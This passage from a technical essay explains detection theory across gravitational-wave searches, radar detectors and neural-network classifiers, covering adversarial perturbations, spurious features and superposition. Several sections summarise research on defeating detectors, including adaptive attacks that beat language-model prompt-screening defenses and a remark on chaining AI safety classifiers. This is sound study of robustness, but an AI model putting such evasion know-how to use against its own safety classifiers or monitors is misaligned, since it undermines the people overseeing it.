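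Using more bands does not solve the problem either. Allen reports that large values of p work poorly in practice, partly because they spread a glitch over many bands and dilute its effect on χ². Later searches combine several checks instead. Gebhard and colleagues describe the PyCBC search software, which uses the χ² values to adjust an event's rank and requires the same template to match at compatible times in all the observatories. To measure how often noise alone passes, the software shifts the recordings against each other by more than the time light takes to travel between the sites. A real wave cannot produce a match between the shifted recordings, so any remaining coincidence is a false alarm. This method does not assume that the noise is Gaussian.

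Researchers can also build templates for the glitches. Tolley (2024), in *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time*, modeled glitches from scattered light, searched for them with a matched filter and subtracted them from the data. The search then recovered simulated signals it had previously missed. This method helps with any disturbance that researchers can model, whereas Allen's test needs only a model of the signal.

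### Four ways to treat a mismatch in radar

Radar engineers face the same problem with directions instead of frequencies. An array of N antennas receives N numbers from each patch of range, and an echo from a given direction produces a known pattern across them, which serves as the template. Off-template signals include echoes from neighboring directions, true echoes received by a badly calibrated array, and a jammer's imitations of echoes.

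A selective detector rejects signals that don't match its template, while a tolerant detector (called "robust" in radar papers) still accepts them. In *Joint ML-Bayesian Approach to Adaptive Radar Detection*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual advice to use tolerant detectors when searching for targets and selective ones when locating them.

The noise covariance is unknown, so the radar estimates it from K nearby patches, called reference cells, that are assumed to be empty. It then uses the estimate to whiten both the input and the template. E is the squared length of the whitened input, and M is the squared length of its component along the whitened template. M/E is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between the whitened input and the whitened template. Coluccia, Fascista and Ricci (2019), in *CFAR Feature Plane*, show that the best-known tests can all be written in terms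 of E and M.

The adaptive matched filter (AMF) uses only M. It is the ordinary matched filter with an estimated covariance in place of the true one, and it ignores energy outside the template.

Kelly's test, which opened the field in 1986, uses M/(K + E). It is a generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT), which estimates every unknown under each hypothesis and then compares how well the two hypotheses fit. Here the unknowns are the echo's strength and the noise covariance, and the test re-estimates the covariance with the tested patch included. The comparison reduces to the ratio (K + E)/(K + E − M), which is large only if removing the supposed echo removes much of the energy. Removing it from a glitch leaves nearly all of the energy, so the test treats the input as unusually strong noise.

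The adaptive coherence estimator (ACE) uses the squared cosine M/E. Scaling the input does not change this score, so a larger input cannot make up for a poor match.

The adaptive beamformer orthogonal rejection test (ABORT) counts a strong off-template input as evidence against a target. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multichannel adaptive signal detection*, it does this by including a fictitious signal perpendicular to the template in its null hypothesis. Its score, (K + M)/(2K + E), exceeds one half exactly when M, the input's energy along the template, is more than half of E, its total energy.

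The next table shows the results of the four tests on three inputs, with 8 antennas, 32 reference cells and thresholds that give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. As before, the true echo has a length of 8, and the glitch has a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.1. The third input is a strong echo of length 20 from a slightly wrong direction, with a squared cosine of 0.52. All lengths are measured after whitening, and the inputs themselves contain no noise. Bold marks an alarm.

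| Test | Score | Threshold | True echo | Glitch | Echo from wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | M | 13 | **64** | **100** | **208** |
| Kelly | M/(K + E) | 0.24 | **0.67** | 0.01 | **0.48** |
| ABORT | (K + M)/(2K + E) | 0.53 | **0.75** | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| ACE | M/E | 0.70 | **1.00** | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Kelly's test rejects the glitch but not the wrong echo. As an input gets stronger, its Kelly score approaches its squared cosine with the template, so any off-template signal with a squared cosine above 0.24 will trigger the test if it is strong enough. The AMF will trigger on a strong enough signal that has any overlap with the template.

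### What selectivity costs

For a given number of antennas and reference cells and a given false-alarm rate, the detection rate of all these tests depends on just two properties of an echo: its signal-to-noise ratio and its squared cosine with the template after whitening by the true covariance. For an echo only two degrees off, whitening lowers the squared cosine from 0.94 to the 0.52 shown in the table. The array and noise follow a simulation in *A Sparse Learning Approach to the Design of Radar Tunable Architectures* (Han, Pallotta and colleagues, 2020), with 8 antennas half a wavelength apart and a correlation of 0.95 between the noise at neighboring antennas. Noise this strongly correlated varies slowly across the array, so it can hardly produce the small differences between neighboring antennas that distinguish the echo from the template, and whitening magnifies those differences.

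Their detection curves show that the more selective detectors miss more targets, even when the echo comes from exactly the right direction. With such echoes, 32 reference cells, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a whitened echo length of about 5, the AMF and Kelly's test detected nearly every target. A variant of ABORT detected 89%, and ACE detected 83%.

For an echo two degrees off, the AMF's detection rate rose from 32% with 16 reference cells to 77% with 40, and the rate for Kelly's test rose from 15% to 60%. More reference cells give a better estimate of the noise, which makes both tests better at detecting echoes from the wrong direction as well as the right one.

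A system can get some of both properties by connecting two detectors in series and raising the alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The adaptive sidelobe blanker, which Liu and colleagues include among many such designs, runs the AMF first and then ACE. The AMF removes weak noise that happens to point along the template, and ACE removes loud inputs that don't point along it. Different pairs of thresholds can give the same false-alarm rate, so an operator can choose how selective the combined detector should be without changing that rate. Developers of AI systems chain safety classifiers in a similar way. A chain can never detect more true targets than either of its stages would alone.

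Han and colleagues built a two-stage detector. One stage estimates which directions on a grid contain echoes and blocks the alarm if the direction under test is not among them. With grid points two degrees apart, the detector accepted an echo from two degrees off the direction under test less than 10% of the time, regardless of the number of reference cells. A finer grid made the detector more selective, but it also missed more true targets.

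A detector can reject mismatched signals without missing more true targets, however. Coluccia and colleagues took the likelihood ratio for the two summary numbers, which requires the true signal-to-noise ratio, and used a fixed guess for that value. With a guess of 10 decibels, their detector found matched targets as often as Kelly's test and rejected mismatched ones about as strongly as the ABORT family. With a guess of 20 decibels, it behaved like the AMF. The simulations used Gaussian noise and a single degree of mismatch, but they show that some older selective detectors missed more true targets than necessary.

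A designer must still choose between selectivity and tolerance, because no detector can both accept and reject the same echo from two degrees off. Selectivity also gives an opponent a second way to hide a target. In the table, adding a perpendicular component of length 5.3 to the true echo makes ACE miss it but leaves the AMF's score unchanged.

### Loud and strange inputs to neural networks

A ReLU network has no built-in protection against very large inputs. It divides input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score follows a single linear formula. If we multiply an input by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where each score is a straight-line function of the input's length. Usually, the gap between the top two scores then grows without limit and the network's reported confidence approaches 100%, whether or not the input resembles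 anything in the training data.

Two things limit this in practice. Many inputs, such as pixel values, have a bounded range. Many networks also contain normalization layers that rescale internal activity to a standard size, so the units after them respond to something close to a cosine. This resembles ACE without the whitening, and it removes the effect of loudness but not of a partial match.

Gebhard and colleagues' gravitational-wave network can be compared directly with the matched filter. They trained a convolutional network on 32,768 stretches of real LIGO recordings, each eight seconds long, and added simulated black-hole mergers to three quarters of them. They used real recordings because simulated noise contains no glitches, and they thought a network might learn to recognize glitches as well as waves.

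They recommend using such a network to flag moments for closer study, because it can analyze recordings much faster than real time. But they argue that it cannot by itself establish that a wave arrived. Its false-alarm rate describes a whole set of test examples and gives every alarm the same significance, however loud the event. Its output also depends on how common signals were in the training data, and they were far more common there than in real recordings.

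Researchers optimized inputs against a network trained to detect gravitational waves. Some of these inputs looked nothing like a gravitational wave, but the network still identified them as one with high confidence. Training on real glitches had not taught it to reject everything that is not a wave. Matched filters can also be fooled, and Allen describes glitches that look nothing like the template but still produce a large score. The result therefore does not show that the network is worse than a matched filter, or how often such inputs would arise by accident. But Allen could use the matched filter's known template to work out what else should be true of the data if the signal were real. The network has no explicit template for a wave, so there is no equally simple check on its answer.

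### Why a small aligned change passes the check

Even with a known template, a consistency check protects only against some inputs. We can split any input into its component along the template and a residual, which is everything perpendicular to the template:

x = (w·x) w + r.

The score depends only on the first part. A consistency check tests whether the residual r is unusual. The glitch of length 100 has a residual of length 99.5, so the check can examine nearly all of it. An adversarial perturbation −Lw, which points opposite to the template, lowers the score by L and leaves r unchanged.

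Allen's chirp illustrates this. Adding −5 times the template to the data lowers each of the four bands' partial scores by 1.25, to 1.00, 1.19, 0.62 and 1.39. The full score falls from 9.2 to 4.2, below a threshold of 5, while χ² stays at 1.3. Adding the template to empty noise would create a false chirp that passes the χ² test just as easily. No test on the same data could detect either change, because the altered data are exactly what a weaker or stronger signal would have produced.

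Checking the input's total energy, or squared length, does not help either. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the noise has a squared length of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141 across inputs. A glitch of length 100 would typically double the squared length, a change of 71 standard deviations. The aligned perturbation of length 4, which reduced that detector to guessing, changes the average squared length by 16, or about a ninth of a standard deviation.

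An attack that is not perfectly aligned with the template leaves a residual outside the template's direction. The strongest l-infinity attack shifts every coordinate by the same amount, so it points along the template only if all the weights have the same size. If the 10,000 weights are Gaussian instead, the attack's cosine with the template is about 0.8, and an attack of length 4 leaves a residual of length 2.4. A defender who knows the template can calculate the residual's direction and build a second matched filter for it. With a d′ of 2.4, this filter would catch about half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But an opponent who learns of the second filter can avoid it by using a slightly weaker attack.

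### Detectors of adversarial inputs

Around 2016 and 2017, many researchers stopped trying to make neural network classifiers resist adversarial perturbations and instead tried to detect the perturbations by looking for unusual statistics in the image or in the network's internal activity. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and defeated all of them. They added the detector to the loss that the attack minimizes, and the attack then found perturbations that fooled both the detector and the classifier. The detectors had relied on statistical traces left by particular attacks, not on properties of adversarial inputs in general.

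Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier labels clean inputs correctly and, for any perturbation up to length ε, either labels the input correctly or rejects it. We can then build a second classifier that never rejects inputs and withstands perturbations up to ε/2. Given a perturbed input, it searches all points within ε/2 for one that the first classifier accepts, and returns that point's label. The search always succeeds because the original clean input is one such point. Every point searched lies within ε of the clean input, so if the first classifier accepts it, its label must be right.

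A linear detector shows where the factor of two comes from. If a clean input lies a distance m from the decision boundary, the detector withstands perturbations shorter than m. If the detector also abstains on any input within a distance b of the boundary, an attacker must move the clean input at least m + b to get a wrong answer accepted. But b must be less than m, or the detector would abstain on the clean input too, so abstaining can at most double the perturbation size it withstands.

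The search in Tramèr's construction would take far too long to run, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists. The theorem is more useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 13 proposed detectors, and for 11 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers knew how to build. This makes it much more likely that the tests used weak attacks, though it does not prove that the claims were wrong.

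More recent results for language models follow the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses, several of which were separate classifiers that screened prompts for attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this case because it applies to attackers who can change an input only by a limited amount, and someone writing a prompt can change as much of the text as they like.

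## Why accurate detectors rely on weak, irrelevant and spurious features

The template determines which small changes can fool a detector. The templates so far have mostly been copies of the signal, which is the best choice only in white noise. In correlated noise, the most accurate template can put large weights on coordinates that contain no signal, or on patterns too faint for people to see. The same calculation shows why a detector trained only for accuracy comes to depend on cues that fail in other settings.

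### Noise-canceling weights

Suppose two equally common classes have means μ and −μ, and the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. With the threshold at 0, a detector with template w has the error rate

Q( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The numerator is the mean score of the first class, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the noise in the score. Their ratio is half of d′, and the best template makes it as large as possible. To find that template, let Σ^½ be the matrix whose square is Σ, and write v = Σ^½w. The ratio becomes v·(Σ^−½μ)/‖v‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is largest when v is a positive multiple of Σ^−½μ, which means that

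w = Σ⁻¹μ,

up to a positive factor. The ratio then equals √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). No nonlinear detector does better, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, twice the same score.

In an example with two coordinates, the first has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of 0 in both classes, so it is pure noise, but it has a correlation of 0.99 with the noise in the first. A detector that uses only the first coordinate is wrong 16% of the time. The formula gives the template (50.25, −49.75), or (1, −0.99) after rescaling. Subtracting 0.99 times the second coordinate reduces the noise standard deviation from 1 to 0.14 and leaves the signal unchanged, so the error rate drops below one in a trillion. Noise-canceling headphones work similarly, using an outer microphone that picks up street noise but not the music.

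The improvement gives an opponent a second coordinate to exploit. With the first coordinate alone, the shortest perturbation that moves a class mean to the boundary has length 1. With the template (1, −0.99), the opponent can lower the first coordinate and raise the second, which reduces the required length to 0.71.

The loss of robustness can be much larger. Suppose the second coordinate records the same noise at a tenth of the strength. The detector must then multiply it by about ten, so the template becomes (1, −9.9). The error rate is as low as before, but the required perturbation shrinks to 0.10.

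This detector's accuracy also depends on the correlation staying the same. If the correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the template (1, −0.99) has an error rate of 1.2%. If it falls to zero, the error rate is 24%, which is worse than ignoring the second coordinate.

### What the weights do not show

A detector's largest weights do not reliably show what it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against assuming that they do. Researchers in this field train classifiers on recordings from many sensors, and a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates. In the example above, the second sensor has almost the same weight as the first but records nothing about the function. If the noise it records is weaker, its weight can be larger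 than the first sensor's.

Multiplying a linear detector's template by the noise covariance Σ recovers the signal pattern μ, since ΣΣ⁻¹μ = μ. For example, multiplying (1, −0.99) by Σ gives (0.02, 0), which correctly places the whole signal in the first sensor. An opponent still needs the template to exploit the detector, because μ describes only the signal.

The difference between pattern and template may also explain why the perturbations that fool image classifiers look like static. Natural images have little power in fine detail, and if the variation within a class does too, Σ⁻¹ magnifies fine detail. This remains a guess about deep networks, because real image classes are not Gaussian and nobody can write down μ and Σ for a class such as photographs of dogs.

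### Why directions with little noise are fragile

If the noise in one direction is uncorrelated with the rest and has standard deviation σ, and the class means lie at ±m, the direction gets the weight m/σ². A detector that used only this direction would have an error rate of Q(m/σ), but an opponent could erase the signal with a shift of m. When m is 0.01 and σ is 0.001, the detector would almost never make an error without an opponent, but a shift of only 0.01 would erase the signal.

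Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe this as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The detector's accuracy depends on distances measured in standard deviations of the noise, which vary with direction, while the opponent's change to the input is limited by its ordinary length, regardless of direction. For Gaussian classes with a fixed total noise variance, they prove that an attack with a penalty on length increases the loss least when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

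The mismatch can put the largest weights on the smallest signals. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) reports simulations with ten informative coordinates. The strongest has a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 10, and the weakest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The formula gives the weakest coordinate a hundred times the weight of the strongest.

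### Antennas and diagonal loading

Antenna engineers met this problem long before deep learning. Two antennas placed much less than a wavelength apart receive nearly the same noise from their surroundings. An engineer can subtract one output from the other with large weights to cancel most of that noise while keeping a signal that arrives along the line joining them. Such an array is unusually directive for its size.

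For noise that arrives equally from all directions, the best weights are again Σ⁻¹ times the signal pattern. With two antennas a tenth of a wavelength apart, these weights improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 3.9 over a single antenna, whereas aligning and adding the two outputs improves it by a factor of 1.1. But the best weights also amplify anything the antennas do not share, such as receiver noise or small calibration errors. Relative to the signal, these independent errors produce six times as much output power as with the simple sum. At a fiftieth of a wavelength, the improvement is 4.0, and independent errors produce about 140 times as much power as with the simple sum.

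Gilbert and Morgan worked out the best design for arrays with random errors in 1955. The solution follows from the formula for the noise in the score. Independent errors of variance τ in every coordinate add τ‖w‖² to its variance, which becomes wᵀ(Σ + τI)w, where I is the identity matrix. The best template is therefore

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ.

Diagonal loading means adding a constant τ to the diagonal of the covariance before inverting it. This barely changes the weights in directions where the noise variance is much larger than τ, but sharply reduces them where the variance is smaller. For the antennas a fiftieth of a wavelength apart, a loading of 0.01 reduces the amplification of errors from 140 to 38, but also reduces the improvement from 4.0 to 2.3. *Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (Cox, Zeskind and Owen, 1987) treated an array's gain against white noise as a measure of its robustness, because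 independent errors pass through the array just as white noise does.

### The same formula against an opponent

Unlike random errors, the best attack under an l2 budget of length L lowers the mean score by L‖w‖ without changing the score's variance. The best defense still has the form (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. Kumano gives a short proof and notes that earlier papers had equivalent results.

Call this template h, and choose τ so that τ‖h‖ = L, which is possible whenever L is smaller than ‖μ‖. Suppose the opponent subtracts τh from every input in the first class and adds τh to every input in the second. This uses exactly the allowed length. The definition of h implies that (Σ + τI)h = μ, so the first class now has the mean

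μ − τh = Σh.

The most accurate template for classes with means ±Σh is Σ⁻¹Σh = h, so no detector, linear or nonlinear, can do better than h against this attack. The attack is also the strongest one against h, because it points along h and has the maximum allowed length. So h has the lowest worst-case error of any detector.

The next table shows the error rates of four templates in the two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.99, against an opponent's perturbations of different lengths.

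| Template | τ | No attack | Length 0.5 | Length 0.7 | Length 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.99) | 0 | below 10⁻¹² | 1.8% | 46% | 81% |
| (1, −0.71) | 0.4 | 0.08% | 11% | 33% | 47% |
| (1, −0.30) | 2.3 | 7.8% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| (1, 0) | infinite | 16% | 31% | 38% | 42% |

The second row is the best detector against an attack of length 0.7, and the third is the best at 0.8. At 0.5, full noise cancellation is still almost the best choice, although its boundary is closer to the class means than that of the detector that ignores the second coordinate. Its scores are so much less noisy that it performs well even after losing a large part of the signal. So a detector whose boundary is closer to the class means will not necessarily do worse under attack. An l-infinity budget leads to a different rule, which depends on the size of each coordinate's mean.

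Kumano also tests whether training finds these templates. The networks are linear transformers, a simplified form of the design behind language models. They receive labeled examples of a new task and then classify one more input. With 1,000 examples and a perturbation length of up to 0.8, ordinary training gave 98.4% accuracy without an attack and 45.1% with one. Training on attacked inputs gave 94.0% without an attack and 77.6% with one. As training data and depth increased, the template applied by the networks trained on attacked inputs came close to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The data were Gaussian by construction, so this confirms the theory under its own assumptions but doesn't show that it describes image classifiers.

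### Why an accurate detector uses spurious features

Suppose we add a new coordinate to a detector that already uses several others. Let m be its mean in the first class, p the mean one would predict for it from the other coordinates, and v the part of its noise variance that the other coordinates do not explain. The quantity μᵀΣ⁻¹μ then rises by

(m − p)² / v.

This is never negative, so the new coordinate can't make the best detector less accurate. The coordinate is useless only if m equals p, for example when it is a noisier copy of a coordinate already in use. In the noise-canceling example, m is 0, but p is 0.99 and v is only 0.02, so the coordinate helps a lot even though it contains no signal.

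The formula has no term for whether a coordinate is related to the target or will keep predicting the label over time. A standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. The background is the spurious feature, and the bird is the core feature because it determines the label in every image.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji et al., 2026) uses a Gaussian model of such a case, in which the core feature has a mean of 1 and the spurious feature a mean of 2, both with unit noise. A detector that uses only the core feature is wrong 16% of the time. One that uses both is wrong 1.3% of the time when they agree. If the spurious feature points to the right class in 95% of the training data and to the wrong one in the rest, the best linear detector gives it almost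 as much weight as the core feature. This detector is wrong on 5.4% of inputs overall, a third of the core-only detector's error rate, but on 72% of the inputs where the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

So training for average accuracy is enough to produce this failure, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

Training on adversarially perturbed inputs can lower or raise a classifier's accuracy when a spurious feature stops predicting the label. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, fitted a linear classifier to data with one core and one spurious feature, used it to perturb the training inputs, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature was uninformative. The second classifier was less accurate than the first,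 under both l2 and l-infinity perturbations, when the spurious feature had been strongly correlated with the label in training and was easier to separate than the core feature. With l-infinity perturbations, the second classifier was more accurate if the correlation had been moderate or if the core feature was easier to separate.

The second part makes sense because an l-infinity attack shifts every coordinate by the same amount, and so removes a larger share of the smaller mean. If the core mean is 1 and the spurious mean is 2, a shift of 0.5 leaves 0.5 and 1.5, and the retrained detector relies more on the spurious feature. If the means are swapped, it relies less on the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they perturbed the data at every training step, but all their data were synthetic, with just two coordinates, so the results don't show what will happen on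 photographs. They are still a reason not to assume that robustness to attack brings robustness to new conditions.

### Do image classifiers use features that people cannot see?

If faint but predictive patterns cause adversarial vulnerability in real networks, then a perturbation should contain real information about the class it imitates. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, added a perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabeled the image to match. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, so it typically changed each coordinate by less than 1% of the brightness range. The new labels look random to a person, who might see a dog labeled as a ship.

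A new classifier trained on these images alone correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labeled test photographs, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the two classifiers scored 87.9% and 96.6%, respectively.

In a second, harder version of the experiment, they relabeled every image of one class with the same wrong class instead of choosing targets at random. The visible features now predicted the new label perfectly, so a classifier that relied on them would give systematically wrong answers on real photographs. The new classifier still got 43.7% right on CIFAR10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both CIFAR10 experiments and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

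Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They took a network trained on attacked images and recorded its activity for each training image in the last layer before the class scores. They then adjusted a different, randomly chosen image until it produced the same activity, and gave it the first image's label. As a control, they repeated this with an ordinary network. The table shows how well classifiers trained on each set did on the original test images.

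| Training data | Training method | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original images | On attacked images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust classifier, but much of the robustness was missing. Crawford and colleagues found an even wider gap under an l-infinity attack of 8/255, where accuracy was 2.0% after training on the rebuilt images and 61.6% after training on attacked ones. They attribute the gap to fragile features that remained in the rebuilt images.

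This account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data should find similar predictive patterns, however faint. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they trained five network designs on the relabeled images. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

One objection is that the wrong labels come from a trained network and so carry information about what it has learned. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the paper, shows that the perturbations are unnecessary. The experiment started with a network trained for only two passes over CIFAR10, with 63.1% test accuracy. A new model trained on unmodified images with wrong labels could then learn to classify correctly labeled test images. According to the comment, the relabeling experiment is a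 special case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

I think this makes it harder to claim that the patterns exist in the data independently of the network that found them. It does less to weaken the claim that they are more than meaningless quirks, because the perturbations could carry only what the network had learned, and that was good enough to classify new photographs.

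Some perturbations seem to be quirks of a single network. Using a method devised by Preetum Nakkiran, Crawford and colleagues built perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Classifiers trained on the perturbed, relabeled images got 11.3% and 7.8% of test images right, about the same as guessing. Small random crops, rotations and color changes of the kind used in training restored the correct answer for 86% of these perturbed images, but for only about 5% of ordinary adversarial ones.

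They then estimated how common such quirks are by comparing the outputs of four other networks before and after each successful attack. A perturbation that barely changed those outputs probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. With a budget of 1/255 per coordinate, 64% of successful attacks changed the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between two classes. The share was 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Shared features therefore account for most of the vulnerability at the larger budgets, but not at the smallest. The estimate assumes that networks with different random starting weights learn the same features.

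### Where optimality stops explaining shortcuts

Detection theory predicts that a detector will use a spurious feature in proportion to the evidence it adds, but networks often use it more than that.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares two ways of training a classifier. A discriminative classifier, the usual kind, learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns how likely each input is under each class and picks the class that makes the input most likely, which is the likelihood-ratio rule with learned densities.

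In their Gaussian test, the core feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so it predicts the label almost perfectly by itself. A spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and over a thousand other coordinates are noise. The generative method, linear discriminant analysis, estimates μ and Σ from the data and uses Σ⁻¹μ. It put almost no weight on the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it was trained on thousands of examples.

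The formula explains the first result. If the spurious feature takes the values ±1, its mean in the first class is 0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 0.8/0.36, or 2.2. The core feature's weight is 1/0.15², or 44. When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, its weight by this formula fell to 2.8, close to that of the spurious feature. The generative method then did worse than logistic regression on data like the training set and on the inputs where the spurious feature was misleading.

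They also trained generative classifiers on five benchmarks, using diffusion models for images and a language model for text, and compared them with classifiers trained in the standard discriminative way. "Shifted data" means images from a new hospital for Camelyon and the group with the lowest accuracy for the other benchmarks. For FMoW, that group's data also come from a later time.

| Benchmark | Data like the training set, standard → generative | Shifted data, standard → generative |
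|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8% → 96.8% | 32.2% → 79.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% → 98.3% | 78.3% → 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% → 62.8% | 27.5% → 35.8% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 92.4% → 91.2% | 50.5% → 69.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% → 79.8% | 53.3% → 61.4% |

If standard classifiers used shortcuts because that was optimal, relying on them less should reduce accuracy on data like the training set. Accuracy did fall on CelebA and CivilComments. On the other three benchmarks, it rose both on data like the training set and on data unlike it, so the standard classifiers were not making the best use of the evidence on those benchmarks. The image comparison is imperfect because the generative models were much larger, although larger discriminative models did no better on Waterbirds. For text, a comparison with identical architectures gave a similar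 result.

The training process is a plausible cause. Once a discriminative network confidently classifies most examples by their background, those examples produce almost no gradient, so training does little to teach the network about the birds. On CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak measured this kind of decline in the gradient for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

The clearest evidence that training prefers simple cues comes from data where a simple cue and a complex cue are both reliable. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles. Optimality does not predict this choice, because when each cue alone gives an error rate near zero, detectors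 that use either cue or both are about equally accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

Shah and colleagues also found that networks could rely on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better. An optimal detector would not favor a feature for its simplicity, because its weights, Σ⁻¹μ, do not depend on how hard a pattern is to learn.

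Researchers now often assume this preference in their models. Garg and colleagues suppose that after a first round of training, a network's prediction matches the spurious feature 98% of the time. If that feature is right for 95% of the images, the remaining 5% should account for about 72% of the network's errors. Their method therefore sends misclassified training images to a separate "hard" branch of the classifier, to find misleading cases without background labels. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds over water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions photographed without a patch, which the same assumption should also have singled out.

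## How overlapping features interfere with one another

A detector for a single pattern can use its whole input to detect it, but a layer inside a neural network has to serve many detectors at once, because later layers extract many features from the same list of numbers. If the templates for two features overlap, the presence of one changes the score for the other. Some researchers argue that this interference is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability.

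### The cross-talk term

Suppose a layer has m units, so its activity is a vector h of m numbers, and it stores n features by adding up one direction for each:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Here aⱼ is the strength of feature j in the current input, and vⱼ is its direction, a vector of length 1. A matched filter for feature i uses vᵢ as its template and gives the score

vᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

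The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is cross-talk from the other features. Cross-talk is zero for every combination of features only if all the directions are perpendicular, and m dimensions can have at most m perpendicular directions. When a layer stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two features share one dimension, h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. Two ReLUs, max(0, h) and max(0, −h), read both features correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they cancel in one of every 10,000 inputs on average. A linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

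Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely present together and a nonlinear unit can remove the small cross-talk that remains, but it can fail completely on unusual combinations. In another of their examples, three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it is present alone. If all three are present at equal strength, they add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

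### How small the overlaps can be

In 1974 Lloyd Welch published a lower limit on the overlaps in any set of signals. To derive one form of it, we can put all the inner products vᵢ·vⱼ into an n by n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues differ from zero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal n/m. That minimum is n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), gives

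mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least 80/1,980, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.20. Random directions in m dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√m, or about 0.224 here, so even the best arrangement is only slightly better. Adding more features barely raises the lower bound, which never exceeds 0.224.

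If all 100 features varied independently and with equal strength, the cross-talk in a typical score would be twice as large as the feature itself. If only two other features were present, both at full strength, the cross-talk would typically be about 0.28 times as large as the feature.

An opponent can choose a worse combination, such as ten other features at half strength with signs that make their overlaps add. With overlaps of 0.20, these features contribute 10 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 1, as much as the absent feature would at full strength. If the signs were random, they would typically contribute 0.32, for the same reason that random noise moves a score much less than an aligned perturbation does.

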